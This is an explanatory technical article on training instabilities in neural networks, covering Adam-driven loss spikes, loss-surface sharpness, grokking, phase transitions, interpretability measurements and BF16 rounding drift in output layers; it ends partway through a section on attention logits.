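# What loss spikes and training instabilities reveal about changes inside neural networks

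## What are loss spikes and sudden drops, and how is internal change measured?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training changes these values step by step until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers monitor training by plotting the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. On most large runs, the loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Sometimes it jumps upward, drops suddenly, or stays flat while the network's answers to new questions improve. Some of these events coincide with a change in how the network computes its answers, while others come only from the training procedure.

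### Loss, gradients and the Adam optimizer

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss, called cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, averaged over tokens. The loss is 0.69 for a correct token given a probability of 0.5, 3.00 for one given 0.05, and zero for one predicted with certainty. An average loss of 0.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.41 for the correct token.

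The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, that measure how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter a small step against its slope, and the learning rate scales the step. Each step uses only a batch, a small sample of the training data, so the loss fluctuates from step to step even when training is going well. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training.

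Language models commonly train with Adam, an optimizer that Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014), or with a close relative of it. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter. With $g_t$ as the gradient at step $t$, they are

$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2 .$$

The first moment $m$ averages the gradient itself, and the second moment $v$ averages its square. Both start at zero and are therefore too small early on, which Adam corrects by setting $\hat m_t=m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)$ and $\hat v_t=v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)$. It then moves the parameter $\theta$:

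$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggest a learning rate of 0.001 and a value of $10^{-8}$ for $\epsilon$, with $\beta_1$ set to 0.9 and $\beta_2$ to 0.999.

The division makes the step almost independent of the gradient's scale. A parameter with a steady gradient of 0.001 and one with a steady gradient of 10 both move by about $\alpha$ per step. With the suggested settings, the first moment averages over roughly the last ten steps and the second moment over roughly the last thousand, so the second responds more slowly when the gradients change. Steps can also exceed $\alpha$. A parameter whose gradient was zero at every earlier step can move by about $3.2\alpha$ when it first receives a nonzero gradient.

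### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, describes a transformer as a series of additions to a shared running total. An embedding first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then adds the outputs of attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons to that vector. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text. Each head scores how well the current position matches each other position, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to combine information from the positions. Multi-layer perceptrons process each position separately.

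The output layer, or unembedding, converts the final vector into logits, one raw score for each possible token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With only two possible tokens and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Because every component adds to the same total, researchers can remove one component's contribution and leave the others in place.

### Four kinds of event

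A **loss spike** is a sudden rise in training loss that soon subsides. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published the training records of six language models and an exact rule for counting spikes. The rule measures the gap between the loss at each step and its recent median, in units of the usual fluctuation. A spike begins when the gap exceeds 5 units and ends when it has stayed below 2 for three steps. During one spike in the largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 and the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 0.41 to 0.34. Both recovered after a single step, and training continued unaffected.

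Another excursion in the same model was much wider. It began at step 84,114, took the loss from about 0.9 to 5.4 and kept it above 2 for 151 steps. The loss was still above its old level at step 84,547, where that branch of the run ends. The team then did a rollback, which means resuming training from an earlier checkpoint, in this case step 82,001. The second pass over the same steps shows no excursion. The team's previous report, *K2-V2* (2025), describes a narrow spike that engineers left alone and a cluster of wide ones that led to a rollback. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes during training, describes treating narrow and wide spikes differently in this way as recent practice.

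**Divergence** is a rise in loss from which the run does not recover, so the loss stays high or keeps climbing. In practice it can be hard to tell from a wide spike, because a rollback ends the run before anyone can see whether the loss would have come down. Recovery is also hard to judge from the training curve alone. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) tracked a small transformer's loss on its 1,800 training sequences and on 200 unseen test sequences. After some spikes, neither loss recovered. After others, the test loss returned to its earlier trend, fell rapidly, or levelled off while the training loss kept falling.

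A **sudden drop** is a fall in loss much faster than the trend before and after it. It appears on the loss curve as a steep descent between two plateaus. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied this pattern in a network small enough for its internal state to be drawn. The network compresses six features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. One solution places five features at the corners of a pentagon and leaves out the sixth, with a loss of 0.069. Another places all six at the corners of a hexagon and lowers the loss to 0.048. In such networks, steep drops occur together with visible rearrangements of the weights.

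The remaining event is grokking, in which a network becomes good at unseen examples long after it has learned the training examples. The training loss stays flat when this happens. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30% of all possible pairs. The networks soon answered every training example correctly, and their training loss became very low. Accuracy on the other pairs stayed poor until around 10,000 passes through the data and then climbed to nearly 100%, in all five random seeds.

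### How researchers measure internal change

Two different mechanisms can predict equally well, so researchers cannot tell from the loss which one a network uses. They therefore describe its inner workings in terms of circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. An internal reorganization is a lasting change in the circuits or representations that produce the network's behaviour. To look for one, researchers apply the same measurement to a series of checkpoints.

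A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the network's internal vectors. If its accuracy rises from one checkpoint to the next, the property has become easier to extract from those vectors, but this doesn't show that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that the network's internal coordinates can also drift during training, so a probe fitted at one checkpoint may fail at another even if the information is still there.

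Ablation tests cause and effect more directly. The experimenter switches a component off, for instance by replacing its output with zero or an average, and measures how much performance suffers. If performance falls sharply, the component is necessary at that checkpoint. To test whether a proposed circuit is sufficient, the experimenter disrupts everything outside it. Circuits seldom pass both tests cleanly. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour, and other pathways can partly compensate for a missing component.

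Some measures target one kind of component. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it, and its score is the share of attention it gives to that following token. A related measure of the model's behaviour is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th. The more negative the result, the more the model gains from the extra context. These scores take little compute, so researchers can calculate them at every checkpoint, but can use them to detect only the changes they already know to look for.

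A progress measure is a quantity computed from a network's internals that tracks a circuit's growth before behaviour changes. Nanda and colleagues first worked out how their finished network does addition. It represents numbers as waves and relies on five particular frequencies. They then defined two measures. Restricted loss is the loss after removing all frequencies except these five, so it measures how well the new circuit performs alone. Excluded loss is the loss after removing only these five, so it measures how well the network performs without the circuit. Both changed steadily during the long period before test accuracy jumped. The method is limited as a warning system because the measures were derived from a network that had already finished changing.

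Abrupt changes during training may often result from gradual growth inside the network. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads slowly developed the same behaviour. Their contributions added up and only the total changed sharply, so a search for a single head that switched on would have found nothing.

### Three meanings of "phase transition"

Many papers call any fast qualitative change in training a phase transition. Barez and colleagues use the term in this loose sense and do not assume that behaviour and internals change together or discontinuously. A steep graph is weak evidence of a phase transition even in this sense. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a hidden score that rises smoothly while a benchmark counts only answers that score above a threshold. The benchmark result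 changes from failure to success when the score passes the threshold, although nothing in the network has changed abruptly.

In statistical physics the term is much stricter. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, explain it with two quantities. A control parameter, in their case the amount of training data, drives the system. An order parameter, such as the strength of a copying pattern in an attention head, tells one phase from another. A true transition exists only in the limit of an infinitely large system, and any real network changes smoothly. The simplest case is a system that settles at the minimum of

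$$S(s)=\tfrac{r}{2}s^2+\tfrac{u}{4}s^4, \qquad u>0,$$

where $s$ is the order parameter and $r$ depends on the control parameter. While $r$ is positive the minimum lies at $s=0$. Once $r$ turns negative it moves away to $s=\pm\sqrt{-r/u}$, starting from zero. This continuous onset is a second-order transition. In a first-order transition the order parameter jumps between two states that are each stable at the time. A change that is fast but remains smooth even in the infinite limit is only a crossover.

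Near a second-order transition, the minimum flattens and fluctuations grow, which could serve as a warning. A first-order transition may occur without this warning. In Lavie and colleagues' model, standard softmax attention produced a first-order transition at about 300 training examples, with an abrupt fall in loss. Simplified linear attention produced a second-order transition and then a crossover.

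It is unclear whether grokking meets the strict definition of a phase transition. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derived a phase-transition description of grokking for two simple tasks. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) sets a harder standard, requiring researchers to vary the size of the system and rule out a smooth crossover. It also notes a rival account in which grokking resembles the slow settling of glass and involves no phase transition.

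The Bayesian sense concerns the posterior, the distribution that says how plausible each setting of the parameters is, given the data. For $n$ training samples, the posterior favours the region of parameter space with the smallest value of approximately

$$nL+\lambda\log n,$$

where $L$ is the region's loss and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. In the six-feature network of Chen and colleagues, the pentagon has $\lambda=7$ and the hexagon $\lambda=8.5$. With little data the simpler pentagon can win despite its higher loss. As $n$ grows, the loss term outweighs the logarithm, and at some critical sample size the posterior jumps to the hexagon. The horizontal axis here is the number of samples, whereas a training curve runs over steps. Chen and colleagues propose that a Bayesian transition stands behind each sudden drop in training. Their toy network fits the idea, but for larger networks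 it is a hypothesis.

### Four tests of a link

When the loss spikes or drops and an internal measure changes at about the same time, four tests help to decide whether the two changes are related.

A loss spike or sudden drop is stronger evidence of an internal change if the two occur together across seeds. Much changes in any stretch of training, so a match in one run may be luck. The Bau Lab, an interpretability group at Northeastern University, tells students in its course notes to expect a genuine transition at a similar point in every seed. Runs with unusual timing are even more informative, because if the drop comes late in one seed and the circuit forms equally late, chance is a poor explanation. Barez and colleagues report that capabilities mostly emerge at similar stages across seeds, but that some runs differ substantially.

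A cause cannot follow its effect, but checkpoints are often too sparse to show whether the loss or the network's internals changed first. In the first phase of training of the largest *K2-Horizon* model, half of the spikes lasted four steps or fewer, while the run saved a checkpoint every 250 steps. The public release is much sparser, with 68 checkpoints for a model whose pre-training alone took 450,000 steps. These checkpoints can show when a slow reorganization happened, but not what happened during a four-step spike. Even when the order is clear, something else may have caused both changes.

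**Removal** tests check whether preventing the internal change also prevents the loss event, or vice versa. Ablation in a finished network does not answer this, because it shows that the network depends on a component now, not that the component's formation caused the event. A better design is a forked run, in which two continuations from the same checkpoint differ in a single factor. Researchers can block or speed up the formation of a circuit and see whether the drop in loss disappears or moves. For spikes, the fork often exists already, since a rollback leaves one branch with the spike and one without. If the same circuits form in both branches, the spike was not necessary for them. If the circuits differ, the spike is not necessarily the cause, because a replay may change more than the spike.

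**Persistence** is whether the change outlasts the event. If the internal measures return to their old values along with the loss, the network was disturbed but not reorganized. The answer can depend on whether the researcher tracks an algorithm or the components that carry it out, because a head can lose its role while the network still performs the same computation. The computation itself can also disappear. Barez and colleagues cite small synthetic experiments in which the ability to learn from context appeared and later gave way to memorized answers while the training loss kept falling.

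## How can the Adam optimizer cause a loss spike by itself?

Adam can produce a loss spike on a problem with one parameter and no network, where there are no circuits whose change could cause it. The spike happens because Adam scales its steps using a running average, called the second moment, that can be out of date.

### The stability threshold

Any optimizer can overshoot if its steps are too long for the curve it is descending. Take the loss $L(\theta)=\tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$, a bowl-shaped curve with its minimum at zero. Its slope at $\theta$ is $\lambda\theta$, and $\lambda$ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Papers on stability usually write the learning rate as $\eta$ instead of Kingma and Ba's $\alpha$. One step of plain gradient descent then gives

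$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\lambda\theta_t=(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t .$$

For positive curvature, the parameter approaches zero only if $|1-\eta\lambda|<1$, which means $\lambda<2/\eta$. Thestability threshold is therefore $2/\eta$, or 20 with a learning rate of 0.1. At a curvature of 15, each step multiplies $\theta$ by −0.5, so the parameter jumps across the minimum but lands closer to it. At a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5, and the loss more than doubles at every step.

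The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes how the loss curves in each direction of parameter space. Its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. If the loss were exactly quadratic and the sharpness exceeded $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, gradient descent would oscillate more and more widely in that direction until the run diverged.

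This usually doesn't happen in real networks. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier experiments in which gradient descent used the whole training set at every step. The sharpness usually rose to $2/\eta$ and then hovered there, while the loss kept falling unevenly. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

### How Adam rescales the curvature

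Adam's division by the square root of the second moment affects stability in the same way as dividing the curvature would. On the curve above, without momentum and with the tiny constant $\epsilon$ left out, a step gives

$$\theta_{t+1}=\left(1-\frac{\eta\lambda}{\sqrt{v_t}}\right)\theta_t .$$

The quantity to compare with $2/\eta$ is now $\lambda/\sqrt{v_t}$, the preconditioned curvature.

Momentum raises the limit. At the threshold the parameter jumps from one side of the minimum to the other, so the gradient changes sign at every step. These alternating gradients partly cancel in the first moment, leaving only $(1-\beta_1)/(1+\beta_1)$ of their size. With the usual $\beta_1=0.9$ that is one nineteenth, so the threshold becomes $38/\eta$. For a whole network, the same reasoning gives a preconditioned Hessian,

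$$\hat H_t=\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}\right)H_t ,$$

apart from a correction that fades early in training. Because this formula already includes the effect of momentum, its largest eigenvalue has the familiar threshold of $2/\eta$.

The derivation treats the second moment as constant, although it changes at every step. Cohen and colleagues tested whether the threshold still holds for real Adam by training several image-recognition networks on full batches. The preconditioned sharpness settled near the predicted value, while in a fully connected network the ordinary sharpness kept rising. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability*, suggest that the higher threshold and this ability to enter sharper regions may explain why Adam is so robust.

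The same rescaling also creates a risk. As training succeeds, gradients shrink and the second moment shrinks after them. This raises the preconditioned curvature even if the loss surface keeps the same shape, and only $\epsilon$ limits the increase.

### A spike on a curve of constant curvature

*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai et al.) demonstrates this on $L(\theta)=\tfrac12\theta^2$, whose curvature is 1 everywhere. Gradient descent converges on this function with any learning rate below 2. With Adam, the loss first fell and then spiked, even at far smaller learning rates. The spike began when $\eta/\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ reached about 38, regardless of the learning rate, as the formula predicts.

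In a run with $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.99$, the preconditioned curvature crossed the threshold at step 782 and the gradients began to grow. A larger second moment would have shortened the steps and restored stability, but the second moment kept falling for another 63 steps. Its square root shrank by a factor of about 0.995 per step, which is $\sqrt{0.99}$, the decay factor when new gradients contribute almost nothing. At that rate, the preconditioned curvature would climb to nearly 1.4 times the threshold. Around step 845, the gradients became large enough to raise the second moment. The preconditioned curvature then dropped back below the threshold, and the loss recovered.

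The delay follows from the update rule for $v_t$, under which the second moment rises only when the new squared gradient exceeds the old average. After a long decline in the gradients, the average still reflects much larger gradients from the past. Suppose the current gradient is a thousandth of $\sqrt{v}$ when the instability starts. The gradient must then grow almost a thousandfold before the second moment stops falling, and on this curve the loss grows almost a millionfold in the meantime.

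With $\beta_1=0.6$ and $\beta_2=0.5$, the second moment followed the gradients closely and the run only oscillated around the threshold. This comparison changes two settings at once, but Bai and colleagues also trained a small network without momentum and varied $\beta_2$ alone. Larger values produced taller spikes, and smaller values produced frequent small oscillations.

Two further experiments support the explanation. Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-3}$, at a learning rate of 0.001, kept the preconditioned curvature below the threshold and eliminated the spike. The loss fell as low as $10^{-300}$, so rounding error was not the cause. Adagrad is an older optimizer that adds up squared gradients without discounting old ones. Its second moment cannot decay, so it cannot spike in this way.

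Bai and colleagues divide the cycle into five stages:

1. The loss falls steadily and the gradients shrink.
2. The second moment decays, which raises the preconditioned curvature.
3. The preconditioned curvature crosses the threshold. The gradients and the loss grow while the second moment is still falling.
4. The gradients become large enough to raise the second moment, and the preconditioned curvature starts to come down.
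5. The preconditioned curvature drops below the threshold and the loss falls again.

For the one-parameter curve without momentum, they proved that this sequence occurs under mild conditions on the starting point and $\beta_2$. They also proved that gradually shrinking the learning rate may not prevent it. If the rate shrinks in proportion to the step number raised to a power between −1 and 0, and $\beta_2$ is close enough to 1, Adam still crosses the threshold.

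### When the loss starts to rise

In a network, the preconditioned sharpness can exceed the threshold for some time before the loss rises. Only the sharpest directions are unstable at first, and progress in the others can outweigh the damage. A better criterion comes from expanding the loss to second order around the current parameters. For a gradient-descent step $-\eta g$, the change in loss is approximately

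$$\Delta L\approx-\eta\lVert g\rVert^2+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g^\top Hg .$$

This is positive, and the loss therefore rises, when

$$\frac{g^\top Hg}{\lVert g\rVert^2}>\frac{2}{\eta}.$$

The left-hand side is the curvature along the gradient, which is the average of the curvatures in all directions, weighted by each direction's share of the squared gradient. Suppose the threshold is 20 and a network has two directions, with curvatures of 30 and 2. If the sharp direction holds 10% of the squared gradient, the average is 4.8 and the loss still falls. As the oscillation grows, that share increases. At 90%, the average is 27.2 and the loss rises.

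For Adam, Bai and colleagues replace $H$ with the preconditioned Hessian. This is a reasonable approximation, but Adam's step does not point along the raw gradient. Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, derived a version that is exact for Adam without momentum. With $D$ as the diagonal matrix of $\sqrt{v}+\epsilon$, the loss rises if and only if

$$\eta\,\frac{g^\top D^{-1}\bar HD^{-1}g}{g^\top D^{-1}g}>2,$$

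where $\bar H$ is a weighted average of the Hessian along the step.

Their experiments also show that the sharpness can be misleading. In a small image classifier trained without momentum, the preconditioned sharpness had a median of 3.35 in the second half of training, above the threshold of 2. But the curvature along the gradient stayed at 2.02, and the network reached 97% accuracy on its training images. Fong and Yang describe the second moment as negative feedback that pulls this curvature towards the threshold from both sides. According to Bai and colleagues, the same feedback produces ripples when it acts quickly and tall spikes when it is delayed.

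### Tests on neural networks

Bai and colleagues first tested the criterion on a network with 20 hidden neurons that learned the function $\sin x+\sin 4x$. Under Adam, the preconditioned sharpness exceeded the threshold at ten points in training, but the loss spiked only seven times, each time when the curvature along the gradient had also crossed the threshold. In a network with 1,000 hidden neurons, the sharpness crossed the threshold at step 179 and the curvature along the gradient crossed it at step 184, when the spike began. Raising $\epsilon$ to 0.1 at step 184 removed the spike. The curvature along Adam's actual update crossed the threshold only after the loss had started to rise, because momentum takes time to follow the gradient.

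The next test used a transformer with about 10 million parameters, trained on 900,000 artificial sequences. Its loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, the second moments of the embedding and of the attention layers' value matrices, which determine what information attention passes on, shrank to 0.999003 of their previous value at each step. This is almost exactly $\beta_2=0.999$, so new gradients were contributing very little.

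Batch noise sometimes pushed the curvature across the threshold without a spike, so Bai and colleagues used the lowest value over three consecutive steps. This measure matched all seven spikes. The match is weaker evidence than a forecast would be, because they devised the rule after inspecting the same run and it needs a measurement from the following step. Retraining with $\beta_2=0.9$ reduced the spikes, which is stronger evidence because it changes the supposed cause.

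The largest test was a language model with 187 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. It spiked repeatedly with $\beta_2=0.999$, even though training capped the size of the gradients. Bai and colleagues examined one spike, between steps 14,250 and 14,400, and found that the curvature along the gradient exceeded the threshold. Lowering $\beta_2$ to 0.9 or 0.85 made spikes less frequent.

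The proofs cover only the one-parameter case, and most of the curvature measurements come from small networks trained on full batches. Measuring curvature in models much larger than 200 million parameters still takes a lot of compute. Bai and colleagues also expect that the shape of the loss surface contributes to spikes in large models, and they cannot yet separate its effect from that of the second moment.

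### The shape of the loss surface as a rival cause

Li, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks*, trace spikes to the loss surface itself. They argue that regions of lower loss are often sharper, so an optimizer that reduces the loss also moves towards instability. Their simplest example has two parameters:

$$f(x,y)=(50x+200)\,y^2-x+5,\qquad x>-4 .$$

Along the valley floor at $y=0$, the loss falls as $x$ increases. The curvature across the valley is $100x+400$, so the valley narrows as $x$ increases. With a learning rate of 0.002, the stability threshold is 1,000, which the curvature reaches at $x=6$. Beyond that point, any small displacement in $y$ grows at every step and the loss rises sharply. The slope in the $x$ direction is $50y^2-1$, which becomes positive once the loss exceeds 9. Gradient descent then moves back towards the wider part of the valley, where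 it is stable again.

This reversal resembles self-stabilization, which Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023) proposed to explain the edge of stability. In their account, the curvature varies from place to place, so growing oscillations push the parameters towards flatter regions. The one-parameter curve of Bai and colleagues has the same curvature everywhere, so only a larger second moment can restore stability.

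Each mechanism can therefore cause a spike without the other. Li and colleagues observed spikes under plain gradient descent, which has no second moment. The sharpness of their networks was above $2/\eta$ while the loss rose and below it while the loss fell. Adam also spikes even on a curve that never becomes sharper.

Both mechanisms can operate when Adam trains a network, and measurements are needed to determine how much each contributes. In the 1,000-neuron network of Bai and colleagues, the ordinary sharpness levelled off early while the preconditioned sharpness kept rising, which suggests that the second moment drove the rise. Cohen and colleagues found that how a network recovers depends on the learning rate. At a low rate, large gradients raised the second moment while the ordinary sharpness kept growing, whereas at a higher rate the network moved to a flatter region.

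The network's design also matters. In *Spike No More*, Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023) prevented spikes in language models of up to 1.7 billion parameters by starting with small weights inside each layer and larger embeddings. These choices limit how much gradients can grow as they pass back through the layers.

### An earlier explanation from very large models

An earlier explanation from Meta also involved the decay of the second moment. In *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023) studied language models with 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion parameters. The largest had prominent loss spikes, the 65-billion-parameter model was moderately unstable, and the two smallest had no such spikes.

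In the largest model, the gradients of some early layers fell below $\epsilon$, which was $10^{-8}$. When both moments are that small, $\epsilon$ dominates the denominator of Adam's formula and the layer's weights almost stop changing. Later layers keep changing, and eventually a batch produces a large gradient in the early layers. Their steps return to full size, the next gradients are larger still, and a chain reaction follows. Gradients in the early layers began to surge one step before the loss did. Because the spike required both an unusual batch and a vulnerable optimizer state, this account also explains why engineers could sometimes avoid a spike by skipping a few hundred batches, even though the same batches caused no trouble when the model saw them later.

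Bai and colleagues later showed that a spike doesn't require an unusual batch, because Adam spikes on a curve with no random data. Their remedy still has a limit, since the 546-billion-parameter model in the older work spiked with $\beta_2=0.95$, a value that recent language models also use. The delay is much shorter at that setting because $\sqrt{v}$ can halve in 27 steps, compared with about 1,400 at 0.999. A slow second moment is therefore unlikely to explain every spike in large models.

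### Can learning set off a spike?

Learning plays a role in the second stage of this account. Bai and colleagues write that gradients diminish in some layers as those layers learn effective representations. Molybog and colleagues similarly place the vanishing gradients in early layers that have already learned good features. If they are right, a spike could be a delayed effect of an internal change rather than the change itself. A layer would finish learning, its gradients would shrink, its second-moment estimate would decay, and the loss would jump some time later.

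The evidence for the first step is weak. Both papers measured the size of the gradients and inferred that the layers had learned something, but gradients can become small for other reasons. On the one-parameter curve they shrink because $\theta$ approaches zero, and Molybog and colleagues note a likely connection to the known problem of gradients shrinking as they pass back through many layers.

Even if learning does set off some spikes, their timing would be weak evidence about that learning, because the delay before a spike depends on $\beta_2$, $\epsilon$ and the learning rate as well as on the layer. The cycle can also repeat without any new learning, so seven spikes need not correspond to seven internal changes.

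A spike might also alter the network after it begins. Molybog and colleagues hypothesize that early features change more drastically when the loss fails to return to its old level. Crossing the threshold does not show whether this happens, since Bai and colleagues found the same crossing before spikes that improved performance on unseen data and before spikes that damaged it. A forked run could test this directly. Bai and colleagues created such a fork when they raised $\epsilon$ at step 184, but they compared only the branches' losses, not their circuits.

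## Which slow changes inside a network make training unstable?

Adam's second moment can fall out of date within a few hundred steps. Other instabilities build up over much longer periods, and researchers can measure this buildup inside the network well before the loss rises. In several well-documented cases, values grow until the computer's number format can no longer represent the small differences that matter.

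Developers now usually train large models in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format. It covers the same range as the standard 32-bit format, FP32, but keeps only eight significant binary digits of each number. The gap between neighbouring values therefore widens as the numbers grow, from about 0.008 between 1 and 2 to 8 between 1,024 and 2,048.

### Drift in the output layer

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) studies runs that look healthy for most of training and then diverge. It calls these divergences "time-bomb spikes", although the loss does not recover. The problem is in the output layer, which has a vector called an output embedding for each token in the vocabulary. The logit of token $i$ is $z_i=e_i\cdot h$, where $e_i$ is its output embedding and $h$ is the network's final vector at that position in the text.

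Let $p_i$ be the probability the network gives to token $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to $e_i$ is $(p_i-y_i)\,h$. The probabilities sum to one and so do the labels, so over the whole vocabulary the gradients cancel:

$$\sum_i (p_i-y_i)\,h=(1-1)\,h=0.$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second is correct. The factors $p_i-y_i$ are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1, which add up to zero, so plain gradient descent would move the three embeddings without changing their mean.

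Adam breaks this balance. The entries of its first moment still sum to zero, but Adam divides each one by the square root of its second moment. Rare tokens tend to have small second moments, so their steps are larger. If the divisors in the example were 1, 1 and 0.1, the three numbers would become 0.7, −0.8 and 1.0, which sum to 0.9. Because a token's frequency hardly changes during training, the imbalance can push the mean output embedding in the same direction for a very long time. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk had already traced the drift to Adam in 2025.

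In exact arithmetic, and without weight decay (a routine shrinking of the weights), the drift would have no effect. Adding a vector $\mu$ to every output embedding adds the same number, $c=\mu\cdot h$, to every logit, and the softmax function ignores a shared shift:

$$\frac{e^{z_i+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}}=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The gradient that flows back into the rest of the network also stays the same, because it contains $\mu$ multiplied by the sum of $p_i-y_i$, which is zero.

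Rounding removes this protection. Logits of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. Subtracting 1,025 from both logits should leave the probabilities unchanged, but BF16 rounds −1,025 and −1,024 to the same value, −1,024, so both probabilities become 0.5. Standard softmax code subtracts the largest logit first, but by then rounding has already erased the difference between the logits. The damage depends on how large the mean logit is compared with the spread of the logits, and in the experiments the relative rounding error rose with this ratio.

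### Experiments on delayed divergence

Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues trained models with 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times what a common rule of thumb recommends for that size. They used seven peak learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. The loss curves were similar for much of training. At the higher rates the logits grew far more, and in several runs the loss eventually turned upward and kept rising.

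A second set of experiments isolated the effect of rounding by varying only the precision of the output layer. The models had 28 million parameters and trained on 16 billion tokens. "Mixed" BF16, the usual setting, stores the weights in FP32 and rounds them for each multiplication. "True" BF16 also stores the output layer's weights and Adam's running averages in 16 bits. A run counted as failed if, in its second half, three evaluations in a row had a loss at least 0.01 above the best so far. The table gives the number of failures among five seeds, with a dash where no result was reported.

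| Peak learning rate | FP32 | BF16 mixed | BF16 true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | – | – | 0 of 5 |
| 0.003 | – | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.01 | – | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.03 | – | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.1 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The logits also grew in the FP32 runs (bottom row), but none of those runs diverged, so growth without coarse rounding was not enough to cause a failure. The team also recomputed the BF16 logits in FP32 from the same final vectors during training, and the gap between the two versions grew by orders of magnitude before each failure.

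These learning rates are deliberately high. At Adam's suggested rate of 0.001, even true BF16 produced no failures. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not fully carry over to larger models under normal settings. They also trained without weight decay and with small batches, because weight decay delays the failure and small batches make it happen sooner. But longer training can expose the problem. When they compared runs of 4, 8, 12 and 16 billion tokens, the shorter ones ended before it became visible.

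### Remedies for the output layer

The best-known remedy is z-loss, which Google's PaLM team introduced in 2022. It adds a penalty to the training loss,

$$\lambda\,(\log Z)^2,\qquad Z=\sum_j e^{z_j},$$

usually with $\lambda=10^{-4}$. Shifting every logit by $c$ changes $\log Z$ by exactly $c$, so the penalty holds down the one quantity that cross-entropy leaves free. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, found that z-loss stopped this kind of divergence in small models. Weight decay also reduced it in the larger models they tested.

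Another remedy, centering, subtracts the mean output embedding from every embedding after each step. As a third remedy, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues propose training the output layer by gradient descent with momentum while keeping Adam for the rest of the network. Gradient descent with momentum has no second moment, so its updates still sum to zero. In the 28-million-parameter models with mixed BF16, each remedy prevented the divergence in all five seeds and kept the rounding error small. Repairing softmax collapse, a separate rounding error in the gradients of confident answers, only delayed the failures in true BF16.

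Something besides drift probably also destabilizes training at extreme learning rates. At a rate of 0.3, a 404-million-parameter model with centering and a specially tuned Adam still diverged, even though centering keeps the mean at zero by construction. Gradient descent with momentum stayed stable at that rate, but in true BF16 it learned more slowly and ended at a noticeably higher loss than the other remedies.

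The same team studied brief loss spikes in models whose normalization layers had no adjustable scale. At the peak of one spike, a model read a passage ending in "The Command" and had to predict "ery", to complete "Commandery". Its loss on that token was 610, which fell to 12.7 when "Command" was replaced with a comma. Particular tokens triggered the spikes because the network and its optimizer were susceptible. Skipping the batches that triggered spikes only postponed the next ones, while giving the normalization layers an adjustable scale greatly reduced the spikes in all five matched pairs of runs.

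### Growing attention logits

Attention heads also use a softmax. A head compares a query vector $q_i$ at the current position with a key vector $k_j$ at each available position, and the score, or attention logit, is

$$\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the list of numbers in each vector. If the queries and keys both double in size, the score quadruples. When the scores become very large, the head puts almost all its weight on a single position.

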